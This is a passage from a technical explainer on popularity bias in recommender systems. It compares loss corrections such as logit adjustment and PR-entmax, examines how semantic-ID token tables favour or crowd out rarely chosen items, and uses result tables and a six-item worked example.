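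Pembek and colleagues tested this on films (MovieLens), shopping (Tmall and Yoochoose) and music streaming (Yambda and Zvuk), with SASRec and with GRU4Rec, a neural network that processes the history one item at a time. They measured novelty on a scale from 0, for an item every user had chosen, to 1, for an item only one user had chosen. The table compares cross-entropy (CE), logit adjustment (LA) and PR-entmax (PR) in lists of ten.

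| Data and model | NDCG: CE | LA | PR | Novelty: CE | LA | PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, SASRec | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.058 | 0.274 | 0.291 | 0.331 |
| MovieLens, GRU4Rec | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.295 |
| Tmall, SASRec | 0.274 | 0.271 | 0.285 | 0.657 | 0.711 | 0.703 |
| Tmall, GRU4Rec | 0.216 | 0.212 | 0.291 | 0.654 | 0.759 | 0.751 |
| Yambda, SASRec | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.098 | 0.553 | 0.626 | 0.671 |
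| Yambda, GRU4Rec | 0.056 | 0.055 | 0.086 | 0.578 | 0.632 | 0.725 |
| Yoochoose, SASRec | 0.203 | 0.194 | 0.209 | 0.606 | 0.653 | 0.646 |
| Yoochoose, GRU4Rec | 0.199 | 0.192 | 0.197 | 0.598 | 0.648 | 0.696 |
| Zvuk, SASRec | 0.218 | 0.214 | 0.222 | 0.550 | 0.637 | 0.686 |
| Zvuk, GRU4Rec | 0.163 | 0.161 | 0.224 | 0.568 | 0.616 | 0.612 |

Logit adjustment and PR-entmax both raised novelty in every case. Logit adjustment lowered accuracy by at most 5%, while PR-entmax was more accurate than cross-entropy in nine of the ten cases. PR-entmax's accuracy gain seems to come from its sparse mapping rather than its popularity term. With SASRec, the mapping was at least as accurate without the popularity term as with it on all five datasets, but its recommendations on MovieLens and Yoochoose were then slightly more popular than those of cross-entropy.

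Training on Zvuk takes about 20% longer than with softmax, because the program has to search for the threshold. There is also an extra setting to tune, θ, which Pembek and colleagues found critical for good results.

### Fixing the length of the embeddings

Popular items tend to have longer embeddings, which raises their inner products with many users' history vectors. Normalisation removes length from the comparison by scoring each item on its angle to the history vector alone:

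score = cos θ / τ

Here θ is that angle and τ is a temperature. In the previous section's example, A outscored B only because its embedding was twice as long. With cosine similarity, B scores 0.9 and A scores 0.5.

We need the temperature because cosines lie between −1 and 1. Without it, the most probable item could be at most e² (about seven) times as probable as the least probable one, which is far too little for a catalogue of thousands. With τ at 0.1, B's score of 0.9 makes it about 55 times as probable as A, which scores 0.5. A low temperature also concentrates training on the negatives that score nearly as high as the chosen item.

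Gupta and colleagues normalised both the item and the session vectors, in training and in ranking. On shopping data published by RetailRocket, an e-commerce personalisation company, the average popularity of recommended items fell from 453 to 399 clicks, and the share of tests in which the right item appeared in the top 20 rose from 58.6% to 61.4%. On Diginetica, another shopping dataset, average popularity fell only from 495 to 487. The new model also differed in two smaller ways, so normalisation may not account for all of these changes. Vector length seems to cause some of the bias but not most of it. Normalisation doesn't change the direction of popular items' vectors, which can still favour those items.

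The temperature, τ, needs careful tuning. In *Adap-τ*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that normalising both users and items raised the recall of matrix factorisation on Amazon books from 0.046 to 0.054. But raising τ from 0.08 to 0.12 lowered recall on the same data by about 10%, and using 0.16, the best value for MovieLens, lowered it by over 30%. They propose setting the temperature automatically, with a higher value for users whose choices are harder to predict.

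Engineers can also normalise after training. In *Test-Time Embedding Normalization for Popularity Bias Mitigation* (2023), Kim, Park and Kim rank items by:

score = cos θ × ‖e‖^(1−p)

Setting p to 0 gives the same ranking as the inner product, and setting it to 1 removes the effect of vector length. Trying several values takes little compute because the model doesn't need retraining. On Gowalla, a record of places people visited, full normalisation of a LightGCN model raised recall from 0.075 to 0.142.

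Wu and colleagues had made the same change to the same kind of model on Gowalla, and recall fell from 0.187 to 0.114. Kim and colleagues sampled their test set so that every item was equally likely to appear, while Wu and colleagues used ordinary held-out choices. These results on real data disagree in the same way as the last two columns of the logit adjustment table.

The teams also disagree about whether sampled softmax alone removes popularity bias, probably in part because they grouped items differently. Kim and colleagues split the Gowalla items into five groups with equal numbers of items, and the most popular group dominated the recommendations. Wu and colleagues used groups with equal numbers of interactions, which can contribute equally to the recommendations even if a typical popular item appears far more often than an obscure one.

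### Giving rare items and rare tokens more weight

Inverse-frequency reweighting multiplies the loss for each example by 1/nᵢ^γ, where nᵢ is the chosen item's number of interactions. At γ = 1, a choice of C in the six-item catalogue counts 12.5 times as much as a choice of A. A flexible model ends up with the same scores as it would under logit adjustment with the same γ, but training depends heavily on a few examples, which makes it noisier. When Pembek and colleagues tested both methods with GRU4Rec on Zvuk, reweighting and logit adjustment reached almost the same novelty (0.619 and 0.616), but reweighting was less accurate (0.143 compared with 0.161).

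The method is often called inverse propensity weighting, although a true propensity is the chance that the system showed the item. If engineers know that the system showed A 500 times and B 20 times, they can weight A's 50 choices by 1/500 and B's 6 choices by 1/20 to get the correct rates of 0.10 and 0.30. Weights based on the number of choices, 1/50 and 1/6, would make the two items equal.

Chiu and colleagues applied a similar idea to the tokens of semantic IDs. A token that occurs n times in the data gets a weight proportional to 1/Eₙ, where:

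Eₙ = (1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β)

Each new occurrence adds less to Eₙ than the one before. Chiu and colleagues set β to 0.99, so Eₙ can't exceed 100 and is already above 99 for a token with 500 occurrences. Their musical instrument data has about 512,000 interactions and 256 tokens per position, so a token occurs about 2,000 times on average. Most tokens therefore get nearly the same weight, and only very rare ones get a noticeably different weight.

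Training starts with the standard loss and a second loss that emphasises the tokens which narrow down the item most, usually the early ones. It then shifts gradually towards the frequency weights. The full method, applied to TIGER, raised the share of tests with the right item in the top five from 3.16% to 3.30% for musical instruments and from 2.40% to 2.64% for Yelp. Accuracy improved for the more popular half of the items and improved more for the less popular half.

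The frequency weights added little to overall accuracy. On Yelp, emphasising early tokens alone reached 2.51%, and adding the frequency weights raised this to 2.53%. Chiu and colleagues did not measure exposure again after the correction, so it is unclear from their results whether TIGER stopped recommending popular items too often.

### Leaving out tokens that lead to no real item

A recommender built on a general language model has another source of wasted effort. At each step, standard training pushes down every token in the vocabulary except the correct one, including tokens that could not continue any real item's name. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MSL*, introduce a masked softmax loss that includes only the valid tokens:

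loss = −Σₜ log [exp(z(correct token at t)) / Σ exp(z(valid tokens at t))]

A prefix tree, which stores every item's name token by token, supplies the valid tokens at each step. In four Amazon datasets, an average of between 9 and 71 tokens were valid, out of a vocabulary of 128,000. With so few alternatives, the correct token often had a probability near one, and training almost stopped. Without a higher temperature, the masked loss did worse than the standard loss on two of the four datasets. With an automatically chosen temperature, the masked loss raised the NDCG of BIGRec, which generates item titles, from 0.018 to 0.029 for toys and from 0.022 to 0.044 for office products.

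Wang and colleagues report accuracy but do not test for popularity bias, and the formula gives little reason to expect masking to affect it directly. Invalid tokens are never correct answers, so a model that fits the data perfectly gives them zero probability and reproduces the same item frequencies with or without the mask. Masking might still help indirectly by leaving more of a short training run for learning users' tastes. It may matter less with semantic IDs, whose vocabularies are much smaller. In the six-item catalogue, every combination of tokens is an item, so the mask would change nothing.

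### Why correcting tokens need not correct items

Of these experiments, only those of Chiu and colleagues used semantic IDs. Wang and colleagues trained on item titles, and the others used models that score whole items, so their results may not carry over to semantic IDs. For instance, a generative recommender with a codebook of 256 tokens can compute the full softmax, so it doesn't need to sample negatives or apply log-Q. Logit adjustment and reweighting could work on tokens, but a token's popularity is the combined popularity of all the items whose IDs contain it.

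In the six-item catalogue, tokens 1 and 2 have 60 and 40 interactions at the first position. At the second position, token 1 has 70 (50 from A and 20 from D), token 2 has 16 and token 3 has 14. The table shows the probabilities that a model without histories would learn under two token corrections. One uses only the weights from Chiu and colleagues, which they rescale to sum to the length of the ID. The other applies full logit adjustment at each position.

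| Item | Share of log | Token weighting | Token logit adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 46% | 26% |
| D | 20% | 14% | 9% |
| E | 10% | 12% | 19% |
| F | 10% | 13% | 22% |
| B | 6% | 9% | 14% |
| C | 4% | 6% | 10% |

Full adjustment of whole items would give each item 17%. Although A is two and a half times as popular as D, both token corrections reduce D by a larger proportion because D shares its second token with A. After token logit adjustment, A is still the most likely item and D is now the least likely. Because the rescaling gives every example the same total weight, the method can only move emphasis between the tokens of an item and cannot make a choice of C count more than a choice of A.

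Logit adjustment works better if it uses each token's frequency given the tokens before it. For A, these frequencies are 60/100 and 50/60, and their product is A's share of the log. All six items then get 17% each. The match is no longer exact once the model conditions on histories, because softmax rescales the probabilities separately after each first token, so engineers still need to check exposure by item.

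### How over-correction shows

The clearest sign is a negative group unfairness for the head, which means that popular items get a smaller share of places than they had in the log. In the earlier table, full logit adjustment gave A a group unfairness of −0.25. Someone who wants equal exposure would accept that value, so engineers need to choose a standard before they choose γ.

Accuracy by group can also reveal the problem. When Wu and colleagues drew negatives from the batch for BPR and two other losses, accuracy rose for obscure items and dropped sharply for popular ones. On Gowalla, BPR's overall recall fell from 0.182 to 0.123. If obscure items gain places in recommendation lists much faster than they gain hits, most of the extra places are going to users who did not want those items.

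Novelty and coverage can keep improving as the recommendations become useless, so neither metric can be relied on to detect the decline. When Pembek and colleagues made their mapping sparser, novelty rose dramatically while accuracy fell substantially. Kim and colleagues found that unpopular groups came to dominate the recommendations as normalisation became stronger, but their balanced test set favours a strong correction.

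If a model scores whole items and was trained with ordinary softmax, engineers can look for these signs before retraining it. They can subtract γ log qᵢ from each score at ranking and raise γ in small steps. At each step they should record the head's group unfairness and the number of hits in the head and the tail on ordinary held-out data. A useful upper limit for γ is the value at which the tail stops gaining hits but the head keeps losing them.

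## How shared tokens change which items are favoured

When the model trains on a user's choice of an item, it changes the scores of that item's tokens, and therefore the scores of every other item that shares any of them. This can help an obscure item, because the model learns about it from interactions with other items, but it can also hurt, because the model must distinguish the item from more popular ones with the same tokens. Which effect is stronger depends on the token table, which assigns each item its semantic ID.

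### One item in two groupings

In the six-item catalogue, users chose B only 6 times, but B's first token, 1, appears in 60 training interactions, 50 of them with A. The model therefore has ten times as much evidence about when to generate that token as it has about B itself. To recommend B, it must then pick B's second token over A's, although users chose A much more often.

Suppose we regroup the catalogue so that A has its own first token, B and C share one, and D, E and F share another.

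| Item | Interactions | Original ID | New ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| B | 6 | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| C | 4 | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
| D | 20 | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| E | 10 | (2, 2) | (3, 2) |
| F | 10 | (2, 3) | (3, 3) |

B's first token now has 10 interactions instead of 60, but B accounts for 60% of them instead of 10%. A model that matches the frequencies in the log still gives B a probability of 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06, as before. The grouping affects B's probability only when the model learns imperfectly from users' histories, as every real model does.

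Suppose a history is five times as common among users who choose B as among other users, and the model has learned what that history implies for the first token but not for the second. With the original IDs, the history raises the probability of first token 1 to 68%, but A receives five sixths of that. B gets 7%, although its true probability is 24%. With the new IDs, B gets 16%.

Suppose a history is five times as common among users who choose A, B or C. With the original IDs, the model can learn this pattern from 60 interactions, most of them with A, and B gets its true probability of 9%. With the new IDs, the model may learn the pattern for A but miss it for B and C, whose shared token has only 10 interactions, in which case B's probability drops to 2%.

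| What the history favours | B's true probability | Original IDs | New IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 24% | 7% | 16% |
| A, B and C | 9% | 9% | 2% |

Sharing a token with a popular item therefore helps B when the same users like both items, and hurts it when B appeals to different people. The new IDs also give B's first token a probability of only 0.10 when there is no user history, so a narrow beam search could drop it.

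Yin and colleagues focus on how sharing tokens can hurt tail items. Ordinary tokenizers ignore popularity, so a tail item may have to outscore head items at several positions of its ID, and nobody controls which positions. They use their gradient starvation argument to explain why the tail item is at a disadvantage at each position. That argument has the problems described earlier, but items that share a prefix compete whether or not it holds.

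### Familiar and unfamiliar transitions

The best evidence for both effects comes from *How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which compares TIGER with SASRec on seven datasets. They trained SASRec with full softmax cross-entropy, removing one of the differences that complicated the original comparison.

They sorted the test cases by what a model needs to get them right. A case counts as memorisation if some user in the training data went directly from the test user's last item to the target item. It counts as generalisation if nobody did, but the model could infer the step from others, for example because users went from the last item to a third item and from the third item to the target. The table shows NDCG for lists of ten.

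| Dataset | Memorisation: SASRec | TIGER | Generalisation: SASRec | TIGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.282 | 0.166 | 0.0128 | 0.0179 |
| Beauty | 0.379 | 0.246 | 0.0134 | 0.0210 |
| Industrial and scientific | 0.245 | 0.235 | 0.0132 | 0.0177 |
| Musical instruments | 0.197 | 0.202 | 0.0173 | 0.0205 |
| Office products | 0.241 | 0.272 | 0.0097 | 0.0154 |
| Steam | 0.386 | 0.389 | 0.0133 | 0.0157 |
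| Yelp | 0.249 | 0.140 | 0.0233 | 0.0213 |

TIGER generalised better than SASRec on every dataset except Yelp. SASRec memorised better on four of the seven datasets, three of them by a wide margin. Memorisation cases made up 4% to 9% of the tests on six datasets and 37% on Steam.

Shared prefixes can account for both results. In over 99% of test cases, users in the training data had moved, within four steps, from some item with the same first token as one of the last four items in the history to some item with the same first token as the target. TIGER can therefore treat many unfamiliar steps between items as familiar steps between tokens. But the same sharing can dilute a specific link. For a step from item i to item j, Ding and colleagues compare two frequencies:

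φ = times j followed i / times anything followed i

ψ = times j's prefix followed i's prefix / times anything followed i's prefix

Suppose that, with the original IDs, B came next after 5 of F's 10 interactions, while D and E, with a combined 30 interactions, never led to an item with first token 1. Then φ is 5/10 = 0.5, but ψ is 5/40, or about 0.13. SASRec can learn the link from F to B directly, whereas TIGER has also learned that items with first token 2 rarely lead to items with first token 1. TIGER did worst relative to SASRec when φ was high and ψ was low, as in this example.

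Ding and colleagues tested this explanation by training TIGER with different codebook sizes while keeping ID length, model size and computation fixed. Smaller codebooks, which make more items share prefixes, improved generalisation by 10.2% and reduced memorisation by 7.6% on average. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with SASRec, because only the codebook size changed.

Reviewers of the conference version, *On the Memorization and Generalization of Generative Recommendation* (2026), objected that it tested only one model of each kind and defined memorisation using only the last item in the history. Ding and colleagues responded by testing two more models. PSID, which uses semantic IDs, generalised better than LRURec, which scores whole items, on six of seven datasets but memorised worse on six of seven.

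This disadvantage may also shrink in larger models. In *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation* (2026), SASRec relied most on memorised steps, followed by a generative recommender built on a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, then TIGER. The language model was the most accurate of the three for users whose next choice a model could predict by memorising.

None of these results measures popularity bias. A step can be unfamiliar even when the target item is popular, so TIGER's better generalisation doesn't necessarily help less popular items. It may even favour popular ones, if TIGER handles an unfamiliar step by generating a common prefix and then the most popular item that begins with it.

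### Token popularity and the CRAB diagnosis

To connect shared tokens with exposure, Chen and colleagues define token popularity in *CRAB* as the total number of training interactions of all the items that carry a token:

P(token) = Σ nᵢ, summed over the items i that carry it

MiniOneRec had a gap of 0.42 in group unfairness between items with the most popular 5% of tokens at each position and items with the least popular 5%. *CRAB* reports that it gave items with popular tokens 1.8 times as much exposure as SASRec did. Chen and colleagues attribute this to similar items getting the same token. The interactions of several popular items accumulate on that token, and the model learns to generate it too often.

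Group unfairness subtracts past interactions, so the gap does not merely reflect that popular items have popular tokens. But it does not establish that the tokens caused the extra exposure, because items with popular tokens tend to be popular themselves, and a recommender that amplifies item popularity for any other reason would also produce a gap. The factor of 1.8 probably compares the gaps of MiniOneRec and SASRec. If so, SASRec, which has no tokens, had a gap of about 0.23, and more than half of MiniOneRec's gap could exist without semantic IDs. The rest might come from tokens, but MiniOneRec also differs from SASRec in its language model, use of text and beam search.

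A fairer test would compare items that have the same number of interactions but tokens of different popularity. If tokens cause the bias, the items with more popular tokens should get more exposure. Training the same model on two token tables and comparing each item's exposure would be better still. *CRAB* comes closer to this experiment because it splits the most popular tokens to correct the bias, but it also changes the training loss.

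Token popularity also doesn't show how interactions are divided among the items that share a token. First token 1 has a popularity of 60 whether A has 50 of those interactions or A, B and C have 20 each, but B has a much better chance of being shown in the second case. In the regrouped catalogue, the popularity of B's first token falls from 60 to 10, while that of its second token rises from 16 to 76 because A, B and D now all have 1 as their second token. Whether *CRAB* would class B's token as popular then depends on the token's position.

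### Popularity inside the token vectors

To add semantic IDs to a language model, engineers usually give each new token a random vector and rely on training to make it meaningful. In *Preserving Item Semantics for Free*, Loveland, Collins and colleagues (2026) examined the vectors that resulted from this kind of training on five datasets. In every dataset, the three main directions along which the vectors of first-position tokens differed captured at least 80% of the variation in the logarithm of token popularity, but at most 22% of the variation in product category.

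They also derived how this can happen. After S training steps of size η, the vector of token v, measured relative to the average token, is:

xᵥ = starting vector + η(nᵥ − n̄) Σₜ h̄ₜ + η Σₜ Δᵥₜ

Here nᵥ is how often token v was the right answer, n̄ is its average over all tokens at that position, and h̄ₜ is the average history vector at step t. The middle term moves common tokens one way along a shared direction and rare tokens the other way. The last term contains everything else, including the downward pushes on a token when it is the wrong answer. As an earlier section showed, those pushes balance the upward ones once the model fits the data. The formula therefore explains how popularity gets into the vectors, but not why the model would overestimate it.

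Loveland and colleagues then used each token's codebook vector as its starting vector, without changing the token table. On the beauty data, the share of popularity captured by the five main directions fell from 0.89 to 0.06, and the share of category rose from 0.25 to 0.64. For items that had been the right answer at most once in training, the top-five hit rate rose by 37% on average across the five datasets. A popular token in the table therefore doesn't have to dominate the trained vectors. The change helped less on film data when the model had first learned to match IDs with item descriptions. In that case, the five directions still captured about 0.70 of popularity, compared with 0.80 for random starting vectors.

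### Equal numbers of items and the hourglass

Many tokenizers try to spread items evenly over tokens, but this does not make the tokens equally popular. With the original IDs, every first token has three items and every second token has two, yet one second token has 70 interactions and another has 14.

A common measure of balance is normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p(k) log p(k) / log K

K is the number of tokens at the position and p(k) is token k's share of the items. A value of 1 means perfect balance. The original six-item table scores 1 at both positions. If p(k) is instead the token's share of interactions, the table scores 0.97 at the first position and 0.74 at the second, which shows the imbalance at the second position.

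Balance by item count also predicts little about accuracy. *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?*, a reproducibility study by Chen and colleagues, compared four kinds of token table on three datasets using the same recommender. The correlation between normalised entropy at the first position and NDCG was −0.02. The balancing term in LETTER's tokenizer raised the entropy by about 0.11 but changed NDCG by at most 0.002.

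In some sets of item IDs, items are spread much less evenly across tokens at the middle position than at the first or last. In *Breaking the Hourglass Phenomenon of Residual Quantization*, Kuai, Chen and colleagues (2024) found this in three-token IDs for hundreds of millions of products at the Chinese retailer JD.com. Items were spread across many tokens at the first and third positions but concentrated on a few at the second, so a diagram of the IDs looked like an hourglass.

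Kuai and colleagues trace this to how residual quantisation works. The first codebook sorts items into clusters, and most items lie close to the centre of their cluster. Subtracting the centre leaves these items with residuals near zero, whichever cluster they came from. A minority of items lie far from any centre and have long residuals. Giving many of the second codebook's tokens to these outliers reduces the total error most, so the majority of items share the few tokens that remain. By the third position, the residuals are similar in length again, and the items spread out across the tokens.

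The crowding affected accuracy. A language model with 0.8 billion parameters ranked the right product in its top ten in 77% of tests when the product's second token was common and in 53% when it was rare. The top result was right in 25% of tests with no help, and in 34% when Kuai and colleagues gave the model the correct first token. It was right in 66% when they swapped the first two positions and supplied what had been the second token, so the second token was clearly the hard part to predict. Crowding may not be the only reason, because a residual may also be less related to a user's search than the broad product type is.

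The hourglass pattern does not always appear. In the tables Chen and colleagues examined for the reproducibility study, normalised entropy was above 0.98 at the second and third positions, and the first position was the uneven one for every method except RQ-Kmeans. Those catalogues had only 14,000 to 25,000 items and used 256 tokens per position, compared with 4,096 per position at JD.com. However, *CRAB* reduced bias most when it split popular tokens at the middle position. Some tokenizers, including the one Loveland and colleagues used, rescale every residual to the same length before choosing the next token, which should weaken the hourglass by removing the difference between short and long residuals.

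### Five kinds of identifier

An item's identifier determines which other items it learns from and which it must be told apart from.

| Identifier | What a tail item shares | Likely effect on the tail |
|---|---|---|
| One atomic ID per item | Nothing | It learns only from its own few interactions |
| Title | Words, with other items and with text on the web | Fame outside the platform can help or hurt it |
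| Text-based semantic ID | Tokens, with items that have similar descriptions | It learns from similar head items but competes with them |
| Interaction-based semantic ID | Tokens, with items the same people choose | Sharing reflects taste, but a few interactions may put it in the wrong group |
| Random code | Tokens, with unrelated items | It competes with them and learns little that is useful |

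Atomic IDs help a model memorise but work poorly for items with little data. *Better Generalization with Semantic IDs* found that replacing video IDs with content vectors in a YouTube ranking model lowered its quality, because the model could no longer memorise as well. Semantic IDs did better than randomly assigned codes on new and long-tail videos, without lowering overall quality.

A recommender that writes titles can draw on what a language model already knows. In *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024) prompted a general-purpose language model to recommend films. They measured bias as the average log popularity of the recommended films minus that of the films in the user's history. The language model showed less popularity bias than conventional recommenders. This result doesn't carry over to models trained on interaction logs to generate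 titles. BIGRec, for example, was much more biased than SASRec in the top position for both films and games. Titles can also be ambiguous, and two films with the same title may differ greatly in popularity.

The reproducibility study's results for interaction-based IDs are mixed. LETTER uses interaction data to adjust text-based IDs, and SEATER arranges items in a tree using vectors learned from interactions. The table shows NDCG for lists of ten items.

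| System | Video games | Short videos | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (atomic IDs) | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| TIGER (text) | 0.027 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| LETTER with TIGER (text and interactions) | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.023 |
| SEATER (interactions) | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.020 |

Interaction data helped with short videos and local businesses but not with games, and no kind of identifier performed best in every case. The tests compared complete systems that differ in more than their IDs, so the results may not be due to the IDs alone. Leaving out new items should also favour interaction-based IDs, which have no data to draw on until people start choosing an item. How the two kinds of ID perform under repeated retraining is a separate question.

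Random codes show how much the similarity between items contributes. When TIGER used them, its accuracy fell below SASRec's. In *SIDScope*, Ding, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran a related test that required no trained recommender. They shuffled the IDs among items of similar popularity, so that each token kept the same number of items and roughly the same popularity. For each user, they then collected 100 candidate items that shared a prefix with something in the user's history. In one table for beauty products, the candidates included 13.2% of users' held-out choices with the real IDs and 1.9% with shuffled ones, while the 100 most popular items would have included 6.9%. For musical instruments, the candidates included 18.8% with the real IDs and 6.2% with shuffled ones, both below the 25.3% for the 100 most popular items.

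Almost all of these comparisons measure accuracy. An exception is *Rethinking Item Tokenization in Generative Recommenders* (2026), which replaced TIGER's fixed tokens on Yelp with units called semantic subwords. The least popular half of items gained exposure in the top position, while the most popular 20% kept about the same amount. So changing identifiers can help unpopular items without hurting the most popular ones, at least on this dataset.

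### New items with no interactions

Semantic IDs should help new items most, because a new item can have tokens that already appear in the training data. Peng, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?* by splitting seven datasets by date, training models only on earlier choices and having them predict later ones. The usual test holds out each user's last choice, so an item that is new to that user can still appear in other users' training data.

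TIGER almost never managed to recommend items it hadn't seen in training. On posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, its top 20 included the right item in 76% of tests when that item had appeared in training and 0.3% when it had not. On cosmetics from the retailer Sephora, the figures were 34% and zero. SASRec also did badly on unseen items, though somewhat better than TIGER on five of the seven datasets. Its few hits are hard to interpret because it had no positive examples of those items in training.

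The few new items that TIGER recommended successfully were mostly ones whose tokens and prefixes had all occurred in training. A new item with a token that no earlier item used has little chance of being recommended, because training has lowered that token's score in every example. An item may also be missed when its tokens are familiar but their combination is new. If token 7 has never followed the prefix (3, 5), the model has learned to give it a very low probability there, even if it readily generates token 7 after other prefixes.

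Giving new items IDs does not by itself make a trained model recommend them. *SIDScope* examined an update to a token table that lacked IDs for 275 new items. The update added the missing IDs but also changed the IDs of 24% of existing items. The old model retrieved none of the new items until it was trained further.

### Items with identical IDs

A new item may get the same ID as an existing item with a very similar description. Established items can also share IDs, and how often they do depends heavily on the tokenizer. *SIDInspector* (2026), an earlier version of *SIDScope*, checked three token tables for the same catalogue of musical products. In the first, 97.7% of items shared an ID with another item. Adding capacity reduced this to 77.9%, and a different tokenizer reduced it to zero.

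Part of the cause lies in how neural tokenizers learn their codebooks. As Wu, Gan and colleagues (2027), in *FineSID*, explain, each item updates only the codebook vector nearest to it. Vectors that start near many items keep improving, while others are rarely the nearest and hardly change, so many items end up on a few tokens. Wu and colleagues object to each of the usual remedies:

- An extra token makes each ID unique but lengthens it, which slows down generation.
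- A training term that encourages balanced use of the tokens can blur real differences between items, especially rare ones.
- Moving a duplicate to the next-nearest free token gives it an ID that fits its description less well.

The extra token can also introduce an imbalance. *SIDScope* examined one table of beauty products in which 12,101 items had 10,619 distinct IDs. If a tokenizer added a final token numbering the items under each ID from 1, at least 10,619 items, or 88%, would have 1 as their final token. If it numbered the most popular item under each ID first, the less popular items sharing that ID would all get rarer tokens.

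Without an extra token, the platform has to choose which of the matching items to show. *SIDScope* compared several rules for this on the same generated IDs. In one test with the beauty table, the right ID was among the 50 generated in 6.4% of cases. Choosing at random among the items with that ID would find the right item in 4.5% of cases, and always choosing the most popular one found it in 5.8%. In a second test, both rules found it in 3.6%. Choosing by popularity is therefore sometimes more accurate, but it gives the less popular duplicate no exposure.

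### Checking a token table before training

An engineer can find many of these problems with only the token table and the log, before paying to train a recommender.

A token's popularity at a given position is the total number of interactions with the items that carry it there. The share held by the top 5% of tokens measures how concentrated popularity is at that position. Normalised entropy over tokens can be calculated with each token weighted by its number of items, and again by its interactions. If only the interaction-weighted entropy is low, the tokenizer has spread the items evenly across tokens but not their popularity.

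**Prefix fan-out** is the number of different tokens that can follow a prefix. In *SIDScope*, one table for musical instruments has 6,250 items, which use 83 first tokens, 3,645 two-token prefixes and 5,729 three-token prefixes. An average first token therefore has 44 possible continuations, while an average two-token prefix has only 1.6. Nearly all the competition in that table is at the first two positions, so a tail item has few rivals left once its first two tokens have been selected.

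**Crowding of tail items.** For each tail item, divide its interactions by those of all items with the same prefix. A low value means that the item must stand out from much more popular ones. Then check whether the tail items have IDs of their own. *SIDScope* uses two measures that are easy to confuse:

allocation = number of different IDs in the tail / number of tail items

unique share = tail items whose ID no other item has / number of tail items

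If tail item B had the same ID as head item A, the five tail items would still have five different IDs, so allocation would be 1, but the unique share would fall to 0.8. In the beauty table with 12,101 items, the least popular third had an allocation of 0.957 but a unique share of 0.822, and 535 of its items shared an ID with a more popular item.

The two groupings of the six-item catalogue show why an engineer needs all three checks:

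| Check | Original IDs | New IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share of interactions, first position | 60% | 50% |
| Largest share of interactions, second position | 70% | 76% |
| Continuations of each first token | 3 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| B's share of its first token's interactions | 10% | 60% |
| Interactions of B's first token | 60 | 10 |

The new IDs reduce B's crowding, but they make the second position less balanced and leave B's first token with little training data. The table alone doesn't show which grouping would give B more exposure, because that depends on whether the people who choose B resemble those who choose A. An engineer can check this by comparing their histories in the log.

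## Rebuilding semantic IDs to protect tail items

When tail items are crowded under popular tokens, an engineer can change the token table by splitting the popular tokens, limiting how much popularity each token carries, or building the IDs of tail items separately from those of head items. All of these methods change which items share tokens, so they can also remove some of the sharing that helps a model learn about tail items.

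### Splitting popular tokens

CRAB starts from a trained recommender and repairs its existing token table. It finds the tokens with the most training interactions and divides each into new tokens, using a clustering step that aims for an even split. This step keeps child tokens (those that come right after the popular token in item IDs) whole, so items under the same child token move together and still share a prefix afterwards.

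In the six-item catalogue, the most even split of first token 1 puts A under one new token and B and C under another. This produces the regrouped catalogue from the previous section. The largest share of interactions under any one first token falls only from 60% to 50%, because no split can divide A's interactions.

Loveland and colleagues give a formula that helps identify tokens worth splitting:

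token popularity = number of items × average popularity of those items

First token 1 has three items with an average of 20 interactions each. Splitting reduces the number of items per token, so it works well on a token with many moderately popular items and poorly on a token with one very popular item. In the Amazon data that Loveland and colleagues examined, differences between first tokens came from both the number of items and the average interactions per item.

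This regrouping leaves few training examples for the first token of B and C. CRAB's second step therefore adds a term to the training loss that pulls the embeddings of sibling tokens together, so a token with little data stays close to its better-trained siblings. If the pull is too strong, the model will treat the siblings as one token again.

On Amazon's industrial and scientific products, CRAB reduced DGU from 0.418 to 0.356 and MGU from 0.109 to 0.091. The right item appeared in the top ten in 15.2% of tests both before and after. CRAB therefore removed about a sixth of the measured bias without lowering accuracy. DGU can't exceed MGU multiplied by the number of groups, so these values must come from at least four groups of items. We can't compare them with results that split items into only a head and a tail.

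CRAB reduced bias most when it split tokens at the middle position, and the six-item catalogue suggests why the last position is less useful. A and D share second token 1, which has 70 interactions. If each had its own second token, the most popular second token would have only 50 interactions, but A would still have 50 of the 60 interactions under first token 1, where B competes with it. Splitting can also go too far at any position. If every token belonged to a single item, the model would be back to atomic IDs, and tail items would no longer benefit from shared tokens.

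### Setting limits on each token's share

Tokenizers can also control popularity when they first build the IDs. *UniRec* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that giving every token the same number of items isn't enough. In traffic data from the online marketplace Shopee, the top 10% of first tokens received 33% of impressions, but the top 10% of two-token prefixes received 88%. Some of this increase is unavoidable because longer prefixes cover fewer items, which brings their traffic closer to the very uneven traffic of single items.

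Their tokenizer puts a cap on each token's total impressions:

impressions of a token's items ≤ τ × average impressions per token

It first assigns each item to the nearest token. If a token is over the cap, it moves some of the token's items to the nearest tokens that have room. Suppose we apply this to the first tokens of the six-item catalogue, using interactions in place of impressions and setting τ to 1.1. The average is 50, so the cap is 55, and token 1 is over it with 60. Moving A would put token 2 over the cap, at 90, so B moves instead, leaving 54 interactions on token 1 and 46 on token 2. B therefore loses its natural group, even though A caused the overload. With three first tokens, the average would be 33, and A would exceed the cap even if it were the only item on its token.

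Shopee's orders rose 4.8% in a live test of the complete UniRec system. That system also generates an item's category, seller and brand before its semantic ID, so the test doesn't show how much the cap contributed.

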